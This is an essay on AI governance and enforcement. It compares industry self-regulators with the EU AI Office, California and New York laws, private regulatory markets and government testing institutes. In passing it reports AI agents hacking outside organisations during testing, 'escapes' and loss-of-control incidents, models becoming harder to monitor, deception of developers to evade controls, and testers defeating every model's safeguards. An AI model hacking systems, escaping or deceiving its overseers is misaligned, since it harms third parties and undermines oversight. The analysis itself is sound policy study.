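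Hardly anyone objected to the FAA delegating work to company engineers. Congress repeatedly pressed the agency to delegate more, and foreign regulators largely accepted American certificates without repeating the tests. The safety record seemed to justify their confidence. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The oil-spill commission's January 2011 report recommended the use of company engineers as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts".

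The FAA's certification decisions were binding, since an airline cannot fly an uncertified aircraft, but Boeing's employees increasingly made those decisions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later disclosed by a House of Representatives committee, 39% of respondents from the unit that made them said they perceived undue pressure. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which the oil-spill commission also describes, is designed to resist such pressure. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office checks compliance. Since the programme began in 1963, the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it.

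The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. On 29 October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

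The FAA lost some of its recognition abroad after the second 737 MAX crash, although its legal mandate had not changed. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it saw no reason to ground the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. European regulators then carried out their own review and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and kept all of that work until September 2025, when it let the company do some of it again.

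### Five conditions compared

The histories suggest five conditions that might help an enforcer win and keep recognition: a state that could step in, members who suffer from each other's failures, buyers or insurers who rely on the verdict, payment that doesn't depend on the result, and visible failures.

| | State threat | Shared fate | Who relies on the verdict | Who pays | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
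| INPO | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Strong | The mutual insurer | Members, by number of sites and reactors | Accidents yes, grades no |
| FATF | Strong: its members are states | Weak | Banks and investors | Member governments | Partly, in published evaluations |
| FSC | Weak | Weak | Retailers and builders | Forest companies, which choose their auditors | Rarely |
| Auditors before 2002 | Present but seldom used | Weak | Investors and lenders | The companies audited | Only after a collapse |
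| FAA and Boeing | Strong on paper | Weak | Airlines and foreign regulators | Boeing paid the engineers who approved its designs | Yes, after a crash |

The threat of stricter government rules explains INPO's success well but hardly explains the FSC's. The FSC exists because governments failed to act, and no government was ready to impose stricter rules on companies that refused to join. Its history suggests that large buyers can partly replace the state, but timber companies could still found a rival body, an option INPO's members did not have.

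Shared fate applies least well to the FATF. A country that tolerates dirty money may attract deposits from stricter ones, and it can even gain business from its neighbours' failures. The FATF got round this by penalising each offending country separately, through its banks. Auditing has the same weakness, with a worse result, since the four remaining large firms took over most of Andersen's clients.

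Investors relied on audit opinions more than retailers relied on timber labels, but this did not save Andersen. Investors could not see how the auditor had reached its opinion, and they assumed that someone else was checking. Once they lost confidence, their reliance made the firm collapse quickly. Nuclear insurers are in a better position than those investors were, because they see the grades, employ people who can interpret them, and lose their own money if the grades are wrong.

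The utilities that INPO inspects pay all its costs, as audit clients pay their auditors, yet INPO helped to force out the management of one of its own members. The difference probably lies in how the utilities pay. The board sets dues for all members based on their number of sites and reactors, and a plant with a bad grade cannot hire a more lenient inspector. Control over the choice of inspector therefore seems to matter more than the source of the money.

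Visibility explains the Forest Stewardship Council's recognition least well, because few buyers will ever see a certified forest. Visibility was also a limited safeguard in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Air crashes are highly visible, but a long period without one made close supervision look unnecessary, and the Federal Aviation Administration's weakness came to light only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

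### Reactors, aircraft and AI models

INPO's inspectors could measure unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses the same way at every plant, and compare each plant's grade with its record over the following years. AI evaluators have no comparable measures for most of the dangers they test for, and a developer may replace a model within months of its evaluation. A developer that got a poor grade could dispute the test instead of explaining the result, and its competitors would struggle to tell who was right.

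Because there are only a few frontier developers, their chief executives can easily meet, but the small number also makes AI more like auditing than nuclear power. INPO could draw on dozens of plants for inspectors with no stake in the result, while five AI developers reviewing each other would be in the position of Deloitte and Andersen. They would also reveal trade secrets to direct competitors. The oil-spill commission expected the same problem with trade secrets in offshore drilling, where technology varies more than in nuclear power, and noted that companies would want assurance that joint safety work didn't break antitrust law.

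Firms are also harder to punish when they have few competitors. Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, including KPMG. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters but settled for $456 million without a trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. A government that depends on two or three AI developers for its own work could be similarly reluctant to punish one of them.

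A utility suspended from INPO would risk losing its insurance and draw the attention of a regulator that can close its plants. Oil companies need a government lease to drill offshore, so the commission suggested making access conditional on joining a safety institute. American developers don't need a federal licence to train a model, so a body modelled on INPO would need others, perhaps insurers, cloud providers or government purchasers, to penalise the developers it expelled. It would also have to stay out of politics. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas the American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards while spending years resisting a federal rule that would have required companies to adopt a full safety management system.

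Of the five cases, the FAA's may be the closest to what AI regulators will face. Most of the expertise will again be inside the companies, and regulators will be tempted to delegate for the same good reasons. In aviation, delegation worked reasonably well while the FAA chose the engineers and understood enough to question them, and it became dangerous as the agency's control over that choice and its technical understanding weakened. AI developers also look to other industries for models, as Anthropic did when it compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners.

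These five are also not a fair sample. People write books about INPO because industry self-regulation rarely succeeds, and about Andersen because its fall was so dramatic. Lesser-known schemes often did badly. In 2004 the SEC began letting investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which it abandoned in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed". American power companies followed a voluntary plan for storing coal ash until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the programme the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, were cutting pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

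Whether an enforcer counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. A comparison written in 2011 would have counted the FAA's delegation to Boeing among the successes, as the oil-spill commission did. INPO's status as a success depends partly on whether the new reactor companies join.

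## Laws that name an enforcer in Europe and the United States

The industry bodies that won recognition in other fields often had a government behind them that could step in. For AI, Europe has given that role to one body, the EU AI Office, while California and New York have mostly told developers to publish their own safety rules and report accidents. The AI Office can ask for much more than either state can, and the European Commission, which it belongs to, can fine developers and have their models withdrawn. But these powers date only from August 2026, and by early December the Office had publicly used only the mildest of them, asking questions.

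### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

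These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime the AI Office held informal talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough.

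Formal enforcement normally begins with a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

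The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also set minimum connection speeds and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, and so what they are looking for. SecureBio had to accept less time with GPT-6 Astra than agreed, but a developer that gave the Commission less access than it demanded would risk a fine.

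Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. The provider can instead offer its own commitments during talks, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to all general-purpose models, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most advanced ones. To make a frontier developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern", so the most obvious measure takes longest to use where the risks are greatest. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or use the separate clause on restricting or recalling a model.

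Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that developer expected to make €1 billion by launching two months early, it could pay the maximum fine and still keep €400 million. The power to keep a model off the European market is therefore the stronger deterrent, because it takes away the profit.

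| Power | When the Commission can use it | Public use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To assess compliance, or when the Scientific Panel asks with good reason | Since August |
| Evaluate a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None reported |
| Request changes, restriction or recall | When necessary and appropriate | None reported |
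| Fine | After preliminary findings and a chance for the provider to reply | None reported |

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and finds an apparent breach, the July regulation lets it stop a model from going on sale without first opening proceedings. None of the four articles mentions such interim measures, so a developer blocked in this way might argue that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

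The Commission would check, judge and punish the developer, so it would do three of the four jobs itself. Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that people will accept such a judge more readily if it is predictable and hears both sides. The procedure partly provides for this by giving a developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and access to the documents they mention. The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which makes the final decision and is controlled by neither the Commission nor developers. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

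### The Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel

The Act describes frontier developers' duties in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, provides much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. European technical standards may eventually replace parts of it.

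Signing the Code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

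Meta still has to obey the Act. It has only given up the easiest way to show compliance, and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Unlike the Seoul commitments, a statute binds companies that never agreed to it.

The signatures are some evidence that developers accept the AI Office, but the developers signed knowing that fines were coming. xAI's choice is more revealing, because a company that only wanted to escape oversight had more reason to avoid the safety chapter. xAI accepted that chapter and objected mostly to the copyright rules, which it called an overreach. Developers can evidently recognise an enforcer on one subject while disputing its rules on another.

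The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office expertise it could not easily hire. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, with no more than three from any one country. The members advise on how to test models and which ones belong in the most demanding category. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, to approve an alert.

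The panel's alerts can lead to an evaluation, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the panel has theoretical authority and the Commission has practical authority. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about the summer's loss-of-control incidents and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. Before it appoints someone to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contract that person has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission may have few experienced evaluators to choose from if it applies this rule strictly, but a rival developer or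 a campaign group could question the result if the rule is applied loosely.

The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. In that respect the arrangement resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The date of 29 August given in an article on the legal website Mondaq is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had received them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une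 série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the last weekend of August.

One group of questions concerned training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal talks. The other group covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

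Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that fails to answer a request under Article 91. For some other AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may decline a simple request. Virkkunen later said that the companies had replied to the questions about safety and that the AI Office was analysing their answers.

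A company's reply to a regulator under threat of a fine is weak evidence that it recognises the regulator's authority. OpenAI and Anthropic provided slightly better evidence in July, when they told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before they told the public, according to a Commission official cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not yet fine anyone at that point. But both companies already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, and the power to fine them was only days or weeks away, so they may still have acted out of fear of a fine.

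On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that the AI Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

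Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't solve this problem, because developers can only report what they have noticed. The Commission would need to inspect the developers' monitoring directly. It has the legal power to request such access but has not publicly done so.

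Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The first case could depend on whether the Act applied. The OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing the models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects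 the EU market.

The companies' argument has some merit. Legislators wrote the exemption so that laboratories could experiment without a regulator's permission, and an accident during an experiment does not obviously turn the system being tested into a product. If the Act applied whenever a system escaped, a developer could not know before a test whether the law covered it.

But Article 55 supports the Commission's case, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting outside the laboratory, even if nobody meant to release it. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be easiest to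 make for a model already on sale, since the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market.

If the Commission fines a developer and the Court of Justice rejects its reading of the law, other developers will have more reason to contest the Commission's demands. If the Commission waits for an easier case, the most serious incidents so far may go unpunished. A narrower decision, such as a fine for an incomplete answer to the November questions, would avoid much of this risk but settle much less.

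### Staff, expertise and American pressure

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended in a report that the office have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

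The FAA relied on about 45 people to supervise Boeing's certification work, with poor results. The AI Office has somewhat more people, but it must watch several large developers, which release new models much more often than Boeing certifies a new aircraft. The office can concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI advised in Soares's article. Money and staff would then go where the danger is greatest, but supervision of all other developers would be weak.

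The Office is also trying to depend less on what developers tell it. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. It has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies could be useful informants because they use the models every day and lose money when a developer hides a fault.

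A first sanction would show developers whether the Commission will use its powers. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". INPO took nine years to convince American nuclear operators that it had real influence. The AI Office may have less time, because developers are deciding now how much effort to put into satisfying it.

The American government is the main outside obstacle to enforcement by the EU's AI Office. Most of the developers the office worries about are American, so almost any serious penalty could start a trade dispute. In July, after the Commission announced €890 million in fines against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Google case shows that the Commission will sometimes fine an American company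 anyway. But the Commission had spent years building its competition and digital-markets enforcement, and the AI Office has no such record.

Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The election may make American criticism of EU enforcement less uniform, but the president still controls trade policy.

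### California and New York

Neither state has anything like the AI Office. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

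A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside that clause. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

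Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The Office of Emergency Services can't punish anyone, and a watchdog such as the Midas Project can only publish its evidence and hope that the attorney general acts. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they can sue an employer that retaliates.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience inspecting banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

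| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | Independent experts, through the Code, or the developer by another route | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks | The AI Office and experts it appoints | An emergency office, from developers' reports | A financial-services office, from developers' reports |
| Who judges | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | A state court | A state court |
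| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible recall | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Letting developers write the rules gives them a reason to promise less, because a company that promises strict tests and misses one has broken the law, while one that promised less may not have. A $1 million penalty is only 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the money alone will hardly matter. A lawsuit by the attorney general could still do real damage, because it would produce documents and testimony, and customers would hear a public official accuse the company of breaking its word.

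The American approach also has an advantage, because a court can compare what a developer published with what it did without having to decide how dangerous a model is. The Commission may have to prove that a developer's assessment of a systemic risk was inadequate, which requires technical staff it is short of. California's law is easier to enforce when developers' promises are specific, but it is weak when they are vague.

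### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments are too slow and have too little expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies accountable to nobody. They propose that the government decide what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

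The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target. They could pay higher salaries than a public agency can. The same firm could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers a different inspection in each. The government would still check the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted part of this idea. In its early form, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models for three years at a time. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if an organisation lost its independence or did the job badly. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage to property.

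Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require every developer to buy regulation, but the early bill made certification voluntary and offered legal protection as the reward. That protection would be most valuable to developers whose models were most likely to hurt someone. Those developers would also have the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier, and the people they injured would find it harder to win compensation.

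The main objection to both schemes is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. The Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though they risked losing their certificates. Developers also have no reason to choose a strict auditor if their customers can't tell it from a lenient one.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would judge private regulators by their results, so a lenient one would risk its whole business for one client. That threat works only if the regulator is likely enough to get caught. Suppose a regulator earns an extra $1 million by passing an unsafe model and has a licence worth $20 million. Leniency stops being profitable once the chance of losing the licence is above 5%. The government could reach that level for self-driving cars by counting crashes. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may give no sign of danger for years, and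 the lenient regulator will keep its licence meanwhile.

A government could raise the odds by retesting some of the models itself. If it retested a random 20% of them, caught 80% of the unsafe ones among them, and always withdrew the licence, a lenient regulator would have a 16% chance of losing $20 million. The expected loss of $3.2 million would be well above the $1 million gain. Retesting a fifth of the models takes fewer people than testing them all, but the government would still need the expert staff that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

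The government must also be willing to withdraw a licence. If only three organisations can test frontier models competently, closing one would leave developers with two, and officials might hesitate, as prosecutors apparently did over KPMG. Assigning testers to developers at random would make testers less tempted to be lenient, but it would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce new ideas. Their proposal therefore looks most promising where results are easy to measure and many firms can do the work, but frontier safety currently meets neither condition.

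California legislators have also considered supervising AI auditors without giving the auditors any power. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan drafted it in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. The register would help customers spot auditors with bad records, but it would do little to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

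### Washington and the states

The federal government could weaken or replace the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any law, because only Congress or a court can do that. But it gave developers reason to expect that the rules might not last, and a company that expects a law to disappear will invest less in complying with it.

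Developers have a serious argument for a single federal law. Each state could define an incident differently, and a small company would find it harder than Google to keep track of fifty definitions. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead, if California decides that it is at least as strict. A stronger reply to the developers' argument is that Congress has so far tried to remove state enforcers without appointing a federal one. Annenberg's survey found that Americans prefer federal leadership, but this isn't evidence that they want states to stop enforcing their laws before the federal government takes over.

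Trump has since created a federal body, the "Super Intelligence Force". On 4 October 2026, shortly after he and technology executives signed the White House Accord, he named Jay Clayton to lead it, with a report due in 120 days. Clayton has enforcement experience, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission when it fined KPMG in 2019. But his new mandate comes from the president, who can change or end it at will. The Force cannot fine a developer or demand access to a model unless an existing statute gives a federal agency that power.

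The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has statutory authority to compel companies to hand over documents and to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises safety measures it doesn't carry out could therefore be breaking a law that long predates AI. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice of this kind. It more often negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company later violates it. Such an order would make a developer's voluntary promise binding.

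Some members of Congress want a permanent regulator. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a 60-day violation could cost $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where their party will have the majority in both chambers.

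## Testing institutes, standards organisations and international bodies

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over a model for testing. The British and American testing institutes have no such power, nor do the committees that write technical standards or the scientific panels that advise governments. Developers still give the institutes some of their most advanced models before release, and a European standard can settle how a company proves that it has obeyed the law. But these bodies all depend on support from others, which the American government withheld several times in 2026.

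### Access by agreement

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international summit on AI safety. The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

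AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

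Developers have practical reasons to agree to voluntary government testing. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attacks that a company cannot easily get elsewhere, and a government test may reassure customers. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, called testing "essential to building trust and confidence". The threat of compulsory testing may also have helped, since a company that expects it gives up little by volunteering. The day before the May agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews.

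The institutes publish only part of what they find. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system. The department added that the report was not intended to recommend policy. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, which limits what it can tell the public.

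Developers act on some of the findings. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that OpenAI found CAISI useful, but weaker evidence that it recognised CAISI's authority. OpenAI could reproduce the attack itself, so it did not have to trust CAISI's finding, and the repair took little effort. A harder test would be an institute advising against a profitable launch because of classified information that the developer could not check. Neither institute has the job of deciding whether a model goes on sale.

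### From safety to security

The British government dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025 and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In June the American government also dropped the word, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, summarised in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not mention loss of control.

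The new name did not put developers off. CAISI had agreements with two before the change and five a year later. The new name may also have helped the institute survive under an administration that associated "safety" with regulation. Other audiences had more reason to worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when governments treat an issue as a security threat, fewer people take part in the decisions and there is less disclosure and debate.

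CAISI has also published work that served its government's interests. Its September 2025 evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a victory for American AI. The findings may be correct, but a Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that CAISI is a neutral judge.

The White House can also decide who runs CAISI. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company. A director's links to companies he will test are a reasonable concern, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. As of May, Congress had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. Doing so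 would make it harder for an administration to change CAISI's leadership or remit.

### When Washington wanted to test first

AISI lost access to some American models in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, which had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

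It is unclear how far the restriction went. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House, but Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American official claimed that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy may have set the order of testing, and AISI may have missed Mythos 5.1 because the model launched before AISI's turn.

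None of the reported reasons for excluding AISI concerned the quality of its work. It regained access through diplomacy. British ministers lobbied the White House and the developers for several weeks, including at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

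AISI also needs support at home, and it has not always worked to keep it. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

A South Korean official told MLex that Washington's influence over the release of models such as Mythos had made leading institutes in other countries uneasy. Many of these institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, so its name no longer includes the word "safety" either.

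The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. An early exercise, on a Meta model that anyone could download, showed that small differences in method can change the results. This work could make it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result as a quirk of one laboratory. But the network cannot give its members access to a model that the developer or its government withholds.

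### A secret standard and a sudden ban

Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, sets a classified threshold for dangerous cyber skills and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they release them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes when one official both writes the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies make the final decision. These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, since they don't depend on developers for money but many depend on the Defense Department.

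The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measures that testers would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the framework was still secret. Test questions should be hidden with good reason, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But a secret standard is much less useful for coordinating anyone else, because customers and insurers cannot penalise a breach of a rule they have never seen.

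The American government has a much stronger tool in export controls. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered allied countries' cyber defenders and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended access for all users. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

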